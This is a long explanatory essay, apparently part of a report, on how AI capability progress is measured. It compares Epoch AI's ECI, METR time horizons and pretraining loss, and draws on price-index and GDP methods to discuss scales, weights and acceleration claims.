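A chart of the ECI shows something close to a straight line, while a chart of METR's time horizons shows a curve that sweeps upward. The two look like rival accounts of AI progress, but most of the difference comes from how the two groups present their results. METR computes a model's time horizon in four steps:

1. METR finds out how long skilled people take to do each task.
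2. The AI model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits an S-curve to the results. If a task takes people a time t, the model's chance of success is σ(α(log h − log t)), where σ is the same function as in the ECI and α is the slope.
4. The time horizon is h, the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

With natural logarithms and a slope of 1, a model with a time horizon of 4 hours has an 80% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task, 50% at a four-hour task and 20% at a 16-hour task.

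This is the ECI's formula with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. But METR publishes h, the time horizon, whereas Epoch AI publishes the capability. Each equal step in log h multiplies h by the same factor. According to Epoch AI, a gain of about 5 ECI points went with a doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. If Epoch AI published 2 to the power of ECI/5 instead, GPT-5 would score 16 times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and with the ECI rising 14 points a year, the best score would double about every four months.

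How large a step between model generations looks depends heavily on the scale used. The table compares two steps using ECI scores from Epoch AI and time horizons, which are 4 minutes for GPT-4, 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Scale | GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Later step relative to earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI points | 23.8 | 5.0 | 21% |
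| Doublings of the time horizon | 6.2 | 1.3 | 21% |
| Minutes of time horizon | 289 | 426 | 147% |

The first two rows agree almost exactly, though partly by luck, because METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is so uncertain. The last row implies that an update released ten weeks after its predecessor was a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Hardly anyone believes that, and the critics conclude that equal numbers of minutes don't represent equal amounts of capability.

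Time horizons have one advantage over the ECI, which is that their units mean something outside the statistical model. A two-hour task takes people twice as long as a one-hour task. But an AI with twice the time horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable. People's working times also grow very quickly with difficulty, and they vary enormously. METR's engineers did some tasks from their own codebase about ten times as fast as the people METR hired to do them, but they surely aren't ten times as capable. The exponential curve may therefore reflect how long people take over difficult work as much as it reflects the pace of AI progress.

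### Choosing a scale as a bet

Forecasters may not need to know which intervals are the true ones. Suppose the best models' capability was 0, 1 and 2 in three successive years. A forecaster who extends the straight line would predict 3.

Another forecaster prefers an exponentiated scale, on which a capability of C becomes e to the power C. The three scores are then 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The last step was 4.7, and another step of that size gives 12.1. The natural logarithm of 12.1 is about 2.5, so this forecaster expects a capability of 2.5 on the original scale.

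On a test with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1, a model with a capability of 3 would score 50%, and one with a capability of 2.5 would score about 38%. When next year's models take the test, their score will be closer to one forecast than the other. One test might mislead, but several tests over several years would show which method works better.

The second forecaster could have kept the exponentiated scale and still avoided the lower forecast by noticing that the scores multiply by 2.7 each year. That gives 20.1 for next year, which is again a capability of 3. A forecast depends on both the scale and the rule for extending it. A forecaster can therefore choose a scale on which past progress follows a simple pattern, then check whether the pattern continues, without deciding whether the steps are equal in any deeper sense.

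In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the reasoning models that had set ECI records up to June. The line gives about 168 for November 9, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 came out that day and scored 174, at the top of the interval. GPT-6 Astra had been about three points above the line in September, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart give its score as 169. The index's method changed in between, but that moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. A forecast that added equal steps on an exponentiated scale would have predicted lower scores than the straight line and missed by more.

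### Whether progress sped up in 2024

That line is much steeper than the one before it. Epoch AI analyzed 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a new record on the index. Two connected lines fit the records better than a single line, and the bend between them falls in April 2024. Progress was about 8 points a year before the bend and 15 after it. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. METR's time horizons showed a smaller speed-up, of 40%, in October 2024.

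In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* reported a broader check covering four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on the second version of WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, used them to predict the following months, then added a data point and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

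For the first three measures, the best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upward did nearly as well, so the exact rate of growth remains uncertain. On WeirdML, one straight line did best, with no sign of a speed-up.

By September, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models were improving by 14 points a year and other models by 6. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the trend lines for the two groups were already 4.7 points apart, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

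The critics' rival explanation is that the tests changed at about the same time as the models. Suppose, for example, that models' knowledge has always improved by 1 unit a year and their reasoning by 2. Tests measure only knowledge before 2024 and only reasoning from then on. An index that links the tests will rise by 1 unit a year until 2024 and by 2 afterward, so progress will seem to double in speed even though neither ability is improving faster than before.

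Real tests did change in roughly this way. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, mostly in mathematics, coding and problems with several steps, where reasoning models are strong. Their slopes on the ECI are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. The critics expected this, because if the index has tilted toward reasoning, the fit will assign higher capability to newer models and steeper slopes to newer tests.

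METR's time horizons also combine two kinds of task. The easiest quarter of the tasks are mostly tiny software actions, and the rest are mostly longer projects. Scores began to rise faster around when the best models had mastered the tiny tasks. A longer project involves many steps in a row, which magnifies small improvements on each step. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step project rises from 35% to 60%.

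METR fits one S-curve to both kinds of task, but one curve evidently doesn't suit both. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes would lower its time horizon by about a quarter. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it drops below 50% at a shorter task length. The speed-up in time horizons may therefore come from the same kind of distortion as the speed-up in the ECI, in which case neither speed-up confirms the other.

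WeirdML fits this explanation, because it is a single benchmark and shows no speed-up. Epoch AI suggests it may also show none because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused on training models to work under such limits. There is also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a speed-up reliably. The mathematics index is also inconclusive, because only one of its main tests dates from before 2024, and that test has a shallower slope than the others.

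Reasoning models clearly did something new. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 on the ECI, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model without reasoning, scored 135.2. The dispute is over how much progress sped up, and in which abilities. Even setting aside the critics' argument, the evidence for a speed-up comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, so companies can train models on huge numbers of problems.

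Running a single set of old and new tests on models from 2022 through 2026 would help settle the dispute. If scores on the older tests also began to rise faster in 2024, a change of tests couldn't be the whole explanation. But models already score near the maximum on many of the older tests, so those scores may have too little room left to rise faster.

A forecaster can use the steeper line to predict next year's ECI whichever side is right, provided that next year's tests resemble this year's. The dispute does matter for judging whether AI research itself has become more productive.

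### How large a step was Mythos Preview?

Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, is hard to compare with earlier models because so few tests were difficult enough for it. Anthropic made the comparison using its own version of the ECI. The company included only models that had set a new high among Claude models, fitted one line to the scores up to a chosen model and another to the scores from that model on, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

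The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the first line ended. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year when the line ended at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 when it ended at Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had come out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the second calculation depends on one short gap. If the same Mythos Preview model had been released later, the ratio would have been lower.

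Most of the benchmarks were too easy to place Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the model's error bars were large. The company was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. It also recalculated the index using only the data available at each earlier release, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend at first.

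Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead of that trend. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released nine days later, was 1.0 point above the same trend. These results fit a single unusually good model at least as well as a lasting increase in the pace of progress, and Anthropic said it didn't know whether the faster trend would continue.

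A steeper slope also doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that human researchers had made the main advances without much help from AI, but it kept the details secret. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast, but that estimate uses the same index, so it depends on the same intervals. Outsiders can't check much of METR's other evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

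People can also describe the size of a step in words. METR (2026) called a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks." This judgment rested mainly on one task and on information from Anthropic. Such a description avoids false precision, but readers can't tell from it whether that step was larger than the one to Mythos Preview.

### Conclusions that need only an order

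Some conclusions hold on any scale that keeps the models in the same order, whichever parts of it someone stretches or compresses.

| Claim | Holds on every such scale? |
|---|---|
| One model is more capable than another | Yes |
| A model held the record for a given number of months | Yes |
| One company is a given number of months behind the leader | Yes |
| The best model had passed a certain level by a certain date | Yes |
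| Progress sped up in 2024 | No |
| One generation was a bigger step than the last | No |
| One model is twice as capable as another | No |

Measuring how long GPT-4 led the ECI requires only a ranking of the models. Mantell and Stewart report that its lead was the longest of any model. In the September data, it lasted from March 2023 to the end of February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus passed it by 0.3 points. Stretching the scale can't change those dates, but measurement error can. The 90% intervals for the two models overlap almost completely, so GPT-4 may have led for longer.

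The ECI's new Bayesian method gives the probability that one model is more capable than another, which doesn't depend on how much capability a point represents. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

Lags in months are often more informative than gaps in points. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to pass that level, in March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. If Chinese models' lag shrinks from eight months to four, they are catching up, whichever of these scales is used.

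Stretching the scale can change the date when AI is forecast to reach a level, but not the date when it passed one. If AI passed the level of human experts last March, stretching the scale moves the AI scores and the expert level together, so they still cross in March. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab extended a straight line through past scores to forecast that AI will reach the lab's Top Performer level in October 2027. On a stretched scale, those scores would no longer lie on that line, and a new straight line through them would give a different date.

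## Choosing weights: what price indices and GDP show

Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up haircuts, steel and surgery, which have no more in common than mathematics and video understanding, yet governments plan their budgets around it. A defender of capability indices can fairly ask why AI forecasters should be stricter than economists about adding up unlike things. The answer depends largely on the weights, because any such total counts some things more heavily than others, and economists have a reason for the weights they use.

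### Adding apples and oranges

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) computes GDP for the United States. BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023) includes this example of an economy that produces only fruit.

| | Year 1 quantity | Year 1 price | Year 2 quantity | Year 2 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 10 | $0.20 | 20 | $0.25 |
| Oranges | 30 | $0.10 | 20 | $0.20 |

Spending rose from $5 to $9, or 80%. Economists use three formulas to work out how much of that rise came from higher prices and how much from more fruit. In each, p is a price, q is a quantity, the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the earlier and later year, and Σ means adding up over all goods.

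- The Laspeyres price index is Σp₁q₀ / Σp₀q₀. It compares the cost of the old basket at new and old prices.
- The Paasche price index is Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₁. It does the same for the new basket.
- The Fisher price index is √(Laspeyres × Paasche).

The old basket cost $5.00 and would cost $8.50 at the new prices, so the Laspeyres index is 1.70. The new basket cost $9.00 and would have cost $6.00 at the old prices, so the Paasche index is 1.50. The Fisher index is 1.60. Swapping prices and quantities in the formulas gives the growth in the amount of fruit, which is 20% by Laspeyres, 6% by Paasche and 13% by Fisher.

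The Laspeyres index is also an average of price changes, weighted by each good's share of spending, which anyone with the receipts can check. Apples accounted for 40% of spending in year 1 and became 25% more expensive, while oranges accounted for 60% and doubled in price, so the index is 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.70.

### Why prices can serve as weights

Economists assume that shoppers spend their money where it does them the most good. So if an apple costs twice as much as an orange, the last apple someone buys must be worth about twice as much to them as the last orange, or they would have bought a different mix. Relative prices therefore show how much buyers value one more of each good compared with the others.

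This reasoning leads to the cost-of-living index, which compares what it costs to be equally well off at two sets of prices:

C(p₁, u) / C(p₀, u),

where C is the lowest cost of reaching a standard of living u. The Laspeyres index tends to overstate this ratio. With $8.50 in year 2, a shopper could buy exactly the old basket, but could probably do better by buying fewer oranges, which have doubled in price, and more apples. The Paasche index tends to err in the other direction. Nobody can observe a standard of living directly, but according to the Brookings Institution (2018), the Fisher index closely approximates a cost-of-living index. So economists have a theory of what the total should measure, and they can use it to choose between formulas.

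The theory doesn't produce one set of weights for everybody. *Introduction, Overview, and Basic Steps for CPI Development*, an International Monetary Fund guide for national statistical offices, recommends that an index's purpose influence every part of its construction. An index for raising pensions in line with prices, for example, could use only pensioners' spending. Some countries publish several indices because one is unlikely to suit every use.

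### New goods and better goods

Baskets go out of date, much as benchmarks do. Until 1996, BEA valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. The goods whose output grows fastest are often those getting cheaper, so valuing them at their old, high prices overstates later growth. Computers made this problem much worse. Steindel explains in *Chain-weighting* that their steep fall in price was a large part of why BEA changed its method.

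Moving the base year also changed past growth rates. In *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth*, Landefeld and Parker recall that these revisions came up in debates about budget projections and monetary policy, though the economy itself had not changed.

BEA now calculates a Fisher index for each pair of consecutive years and multiplies the results, which economists call chaining. If the amount of fruit grows 13% in one year and 5% in the next, the chained index rises by 1.13 × 1.05 − 1, or about 19%. Pears that first go on sale in year 2 can enter the calculation in year 3, when there are two years of pear prices to compare. Linking two benchmarks also depends on an overlap, which consists of models tested on both.

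Chaining doesn't help when a new product replaces an old one at the same price but is much better. A matched-model index, which follows the price of each product from one period to the next, would show no change. A hedonic index adjusts for quality by estimating how much buyers pay for a product's characteristics. Suppose a $1,000 computer replaces one that had the same price but half the memory. If computers with twice the memory usually cost 25% more, the new one is worth $1,250 at the old prices. It sells for $1,000, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 20%.

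### Coding, writing and no market

Suppose an AI model could complete 10 coding tasks and 10 writing tasks a day last year, and can complete 30 and 11 this year. These are counts, so the problem of unequal intervals doesn't arise. If each kind of task counts equally, the total rises 105%, from 20 to 41. If a writing task counts nine times as much as a coding task, the total rises 29%, from 100 (10 + 90) to 129 (30 + 99).

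Both calculations are correct, and other positive weights could give any figure between 10% and 200%. An economist would choose 105% if clients paid the same for both kinds of task, and 29% if they paid $10 for a coding task and $90 for a writing task. But nobody buys correct answers to GPQA or FrontierMath questions, so there are no prices to use as weights.

The ECI still has weights, although nobody sets them by hand. A benchmark with a steep slope has more influence on the scores of models near its difficulty, and subjects with more benchmarks also count for more. The weights depend on which tests people have written and how sharply those tests separate models, not on how useful each skill is.

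To predict how much office work AI will be able to do, a forecaster could reasonably weight each kind of task by the wages employers pay for it. Those weights would have to change as AI spread. Suppose coding and writing tasks both cost $10 last year, and coding tasks cost $2 this year. Output has grown by 105% at the old prices, 42% at the new ones and 70% by the Fisher formula.

If the weights used up-to-date prices, the skills that AI has made cheap would count for less and less. National accounts show a similar effect. *Quantity Measurement, Balanced Growth, and Welfare in Multi–Sector Growth Models* (Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi, 2019) finds that the Fisher index captures the slowdown in growth when spending shifts toward services whose productivity improves slowly. AI benchmarks have tended to shift toward areas of fast improvement instead, since many new ones test mathematics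 and coding, where models have improved fastest. An index weighted by wages might therefore show slower progress than the ECI, even with the same underlying results.

### What GDP can and can't predict

GDP is useful for forecasting mainly because of its track record. Unemployment usually falls when GDP grows quickly, a pattern that Arthur Okun described in 1962 and economists now call Okun's law. Tax revenue also tends to rise with GDP. Forecasters have had decades to see how closely these relationships hold and when they fail, and they can use them without settling what GDP ultimately measures.

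The economist Simon Kuznets, who led the first official estimates of US national income, told Congress in 1934 that they were a poor guide to the nation's welfare. He later argued for leaving out spending on weapons and most advertising, which would have given both a weight of zero. Economists can use market prices to weight the things they count, but someone still has to decide what to count.

In 2009 a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi warned that treating GDP as a measure of well-being could lead to bad policy, because GDP mostly measures market production. The commission recommended using several indicators. To illustrate why, it described a car dashboard that combined speed and remaining fuel into a single number, which would not help the driver.

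GDP can therefore be good for predicting tax revenue but bad for judging whether people are better off. The same could be true of a capability index. If the ECI predicted AI companies' revenue well, that would be almost no reason to use it for predicting cyberattacks.

### The quarrel over capital

Economists have also used an aggregate that is much harder to defend. A common model of the economy is the production function

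Y = A × K^s × L^(1−s),

where Y is output, L is labor, K is capital, A is the level of technology and s is a number between 0 and 1. K combines lathes, trucks and office buildings into one quantity. In the 1950s Joan Robinson, an economist at Cambridge University, asked what units K was in. Adding up the machines by price seems natural, but a machine's price depends on the rate of interest or profit, and many economists wanted to use K to explain the rate of profit.

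Paul Samuelson, who had defended the simple model, published an example in 1966 that shows how serious this problem is. There are two ways to make the same drink. Method A takes 7 units of labor two years before the sale. Method B takes 2 units three years before and 6 units one year before. At an interest rate of r, Method A costs 7(1 + r)² and Method B costs 2(1 + r)³ + 6(1 + r).

| Interest rate | Cost of Method A | Cost of Method B | Cheaper method |
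|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 | 8.0 | A |
| 75% | 21.4 | 21.2 | B |
| 200% | 63.0 | 72.0 | A |

Firms that give up Method A as the interest rate rises go back to it at any rate above 100%. They would never go back if Method A just used more capital than Method B, because a rising rate would keep making it less attractive. So nobody can rank the two methods by how much capital they use without first choosing an interest rate, as Samuelson conceded. In the fruit example, the choice of prices changed the size of the growth, but here the choice of interest rate can change even the order of the two methods.

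Many economists went on using K, partly because production functions fit the data so well. In 1974 Anwar Shaikh argued that the good fit was a matter of accounting. All income goes to either wages or profits, so

Y = wL + rK,

where w is the wage and r is now the rate of profit. Suppose profits are always a share s of income. Writing g for a growth rate, the identity then implies

g(Y) = [s × g(r) + (1 − s) × g(w)] + s × g(K) + (1 − s) × g(L).

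The production function implies the same equation with g(A) in place of the square brackets. If the analyst lets A take whatever values make the equation balance, the function will fit any economy with steady shares, regardless of how its factories work. Shaikh demonstrated this by fitting a production function almost perfectly to invented data that spelled HUMBUG when plotted.

Robert Solow, whose work Shaikh was criticizing, replied that the production function no longer fitted the HUMBUG data once technology was assumed to improve at a steady rate. This is a fair answer, because a good fit is stronger evidence for a model that could have failed to fit. But a false model can fit the data for quite a long time. In 1971 Franklin Fisher (not the Fisher of the price index) simulated economies in which no true aggregate production function existed. An aggregate function fitted to their data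 still predicted wages well whenever labor's share of income happened to stay roughly constant.

Franklin Fisher's result is both encouraging and worrying for AI forecasters, because an index might predict well for years because companies keep improving the same mix of abilities, then fail when they change the mix. Forecasters couldn't foresee that failure from how closely the index fitted past scores. One number per model could easily have fitted the scores badly, so the ECI isn't an accounting identity, but an index will always tend to agree with the benchmarks used to build it.

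### Price indices for AI itself

The easiest way to apply price indices to AI is to follow the cost of a fixed result. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report Epoch AI's estimates of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell in less than 18 months from about 30 cents a question, in January 2025, to 0.04 cents. Across the benchmarks, the cost of a given score fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

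These comparisons don't require a general measure of capability, because each one holds the score on a single benchmark fixed. Weights are needed only to combine the results into one rate. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics, so a different mix of benchmarks would have given a different average. Rates can also vary widely within a subject. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that costs fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 and only 3.2-fold on AIME 2024, both sets of competition mathematics problems.

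How fast cost falls also depends on the level of performance. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of achieving a score falls 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up. An average over many scores therefore also depends on how many of them are new.

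Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, goes further and builds a hedonic index with capability as the measure of quality. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores, and then estimated

log(price) = α + β × capability + δ,

where δ has a separate value for each month. β measures how much more companies charge for a more capable model, and the changes in δ show how prices move when capability is held constant.

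From January 2025 to July 2026, Zhu's matched-model index fell by about 7% a year, while the hedonic index fell by about 40%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, which a matched-model index doesn't count as a price decline. Half of the hedonic index's decline came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models entered the data, and the index didn't fall from January to July 2026. Zhu says the period is too short and uneven for its rate of decline to be used to forecast later rates.

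A 13-fold fall is a fall of about 92%, far larger than 40%. But Roodman and Bye track the lowest cost of answering a question at a given level, so a single cheap model can lower their figure immediately, whereas Zhu tracks the list price per token (a word or piece of a word) across all models on sale.

Zhu's audit of the capability scale is more useful than the price estimate for judging capability indices. Ten benchmarks link the older models to the newer ones. Six of them worked differently for models from different years, possibly because some companies had trained on leaked questions. Zhu recalculated the index without those six, using three ways of handling errors in the capability estimates.

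| Treatment of errors | Yearly price fall, all ten benchmarks | Yearly price fall, without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 59% | 32% |
| Pull uncertain estimates toward those of similar models | 53% | 30% |
| Average over many plausible values (chosen in advance) | 40% | 29% |

Removing the six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions, but it changed the distances between models. This cut the estimated price fall by nearly half in the first two rows. In the last row the change is small enough to be due to chance. Without the six benchmarks, the 95% intervals in the last two rows also include a price fall of zero. A hedonic index depends on the distances between models on the capability scale, so it also has the y-axis problem. Computer makers had less trouble with this because memory is measured in agreed units.

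Zhu also splits the fall in the index into the change in the average list price and an adjustment for the rising capability of the models on sale. The average list price rose by about 7% a year, so the adjustment accounts for the whole decline. This split is partly arithmetic of the kind Shaikh described, since the two parts would add up to the total with any numbers in place of capability. But if the capability scores had nothing to do with what companies charge, β and the adjustment would be close to zero. The adjustment is large, so the scores do track something that affects prices.

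That gives capability as a whole a market price, but it doesn't show how much weight coding should get relative to writing. A forecaster could try to estimate these weights by giving each ability its own β, as hedonic studies of computers do for speed and memory. This would be difficult because models that are good at one thing are usually good at the others, and companies sell all of a model's abilities together at one price. List prices may also reflect subsidies more than what buyers value.

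Spending data would also help weight the models. Zhu has no spending data for the full period, so a model that hardly anyone uses counts as much as a popular one. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, the quality-adjusted price fell about 7-fold a year when every model counted equally and about 22-fold when heavily used models counted more. The intervals overlap, but the gap suggests that an unweighted index leaves out a lot.

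### A total or a common cause

GDP is a total, and prices justify its weights. It doesn't depend on a single hidden quantity causing the sales of both apples and oranges. The ECI is based on the idea that one underlying ability produces the scores on all the benchmarks. If that is true, its weights need no economic justification, because each benchmark is an imperfect measure of the same ability and the more precise ones should count for more.

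Someone who defends the ECI by pointing to GDP is therefore defending a different kind of index. If no single ability underlies the scores, the index is a total and needs weights that suit its purpose, as a price index for pensioners does. If one does, the comparison with GDP is irrelevant, and the case for the ECI depends on the evidence that the ability exists.

Price indices and GDP show that adding unlike things can be meaningful. They are a precedent for a capability index with published weights, chosen for a stated forecast and checked against what happens later. Forecasters can also recalculate the index with other reasonable weights. Ho and colleagues' estimated rate of progress held fairly steady when they left out random sets of benchmarks. But dropping benchmarks can't show what would happen if the index gave more weight to work that no benchmark covers, which includes much of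 the work employers pay for.

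## Choosing between pretraining loss and a benchmark index

One way to avoid choosing and weighting benchmarks is to use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI companies compare their progress by this measure. Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In one of Kaplan's examples, the model with the better loss scores lower on a capability index, so forecasters who want a single number have to decide which measure to believe.

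### How to calculate the loss

A language model reads text as tokens and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to get from these probabilities to a loss. For each token in a test text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really did come next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

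loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, so people also call the loss log-perplexity.

Suppose a line of computer code begins with "for", and a model has to predict the next three tokens.

| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| i | 25% | 1.39 |
| in | 80% | 0.22 |
| range | 50% | 0.69 |

The average loss is 0.77, which makes the perplexity about 2.15. On average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A model that assigned probability 1 to every correct token would have a loss of 0.

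A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a computer needs less space to store text that it can mostly predict. Pachocki sees this compressor as the source of modern AI's intelligence, and sees most of the other techniques companies use as ways to harness it.

### What loss does better than benchmarks

Loss registers small improvements. If a model raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 10%, its loss on that token halves, from 4.6 to 2.3, although it would still usually give the wrong answer. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 all scored about chance on MMLU, so the benchmark could not separate them, but loss can distinguish between models that weak.

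It also has no ceiling in practice. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor somewhere above 0, but there is no sign yet that models have reached it. And it follows scaling laws, which commonly take the form

loss = E + a / C^b,

where C is the amount of computation, E is the floor, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from small models. Suppose the floor is 0.50, the loss is now 0.90, and each tenfold increase in computation removes a tenth of the gap between them. The loss will then fall to 0.86, 0.82 and 0.79. OpenAI used a law of this kind to predict GPT-4's loss. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and agrees that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

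Loss has to be measured on text that is new to the model, so OpenAI uses its own private code. According to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a conversation with the team that built that model, the team considered this code its best test and joked that a model is its loss on the company's codebase.

Pretraining loss has a weighting problem too. It counts every token equally, so a closing bracket matters as much as the one digit that makes a calculation correct. Someone also has to choose the text, and a model's loss on OpenAI's code is weak evidence of how well it understands Welsh.

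### The abilities at each level

OpenAI had rarely disclosed such figures before. The news site overfeed.news lists Pachocki's main values in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The middle column below shows each value as the average probability (geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct token.

| Loss | Typical probability | What Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
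| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative capabilities, which Pachocki expects |

GPT-3.5 was a chatbot that struggled with school mathematics, and the model at 0.76 was making discoveries. A rise from 37% to 47% doesn't sound like that large a difference. The unit has an exact meaning, since it determines how much space the text takes up, but nobody can tell from it what a model can do.

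People worked out the right-hand column afterward, except for its last row, which is a prediction but says only "transformative", a term too vague to check. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who observes that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A forecaster can extrapolate the loss with some confidence and still not know what the resulting model will be able to do.

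### Seven times faster since February

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed OpenAI's figures for METR on 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code. Two lines that meet in February 2026 fit the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, we would expect the decline to slow, because each further tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by less.

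Forecasts depend heavily on the slope. Getting from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 would take five or six months at the new rate, but about three years at the old one. Pachocki thinks the new rate could increase, since AI could conceivably bring a great many advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

Cotra and colleagues treated the result cautiously, leaving OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit and asking for more data. There is good reason for caution, since the steep line covers less than a year and only a handful of models. Its dates are mostly release dates, so it would also look steeper if OpenAI had begun releasing models sooner after pretraining. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

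A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could create an artifact. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. The older model's tokenizer splits the file into 1,250 tokens, so its average loss is 0.80. The newer model's tokenizer uses longer tokens and produces only 1,100, so its average is 0.91. OpenAI adopted a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o. If its chart doesn't correct for this, it makes models from GPT-4o on look worse relative to GPT-4 than they are. In that case, progress during the slow period was faster than it appears, and the speed-up was smaller than sevenfold. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters in the file, rather than tokens, would largely avoid the problem.

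Even if the measurements were perfect, AI progress as a whole would not have become seven times as fast. Nearly all of the decline in pretraining loss before 2026 came with GPT-4 in early 2023. The loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while the ECI rose quickly and its trend became steeper in 2024. Epoch AI finds that several things changed within a few months of each other around then, including heavier use of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the training rewards its successes. RL comes after pretraining, so it doesn't affect the pretraining loss. The factor of seven is large partly because pretraining loss didn't reflect most of the gains OpenAI's models made in the earlier period.

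### Equal losses and unequal scores

Kaplan compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI, often called the AECI. Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

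The first three models differ in loss by only about 0.002, so they are tied for last place on that measure. On the index they differ by 22 points, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's public index. GPT-4.5 ranks first by loss but third on the index, below o1 and o3.

Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss usually indicates a model's minimum capability but not its maximum, because later training can make the model much more capable.

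Anthropic's index gives o1 a score of 142.5, very close to the 142.7 it has on Epoch AI's public index. This is some reason to trust Anthropic's index, which nobody outside the company can recalculate because most of its benchmarks are private. The ranking also agrees with what each company was trying to do. OpenAI trained o1 and o3, but not GPT-4.5, to reason at length before answering. Pachocki accepts that such reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity.

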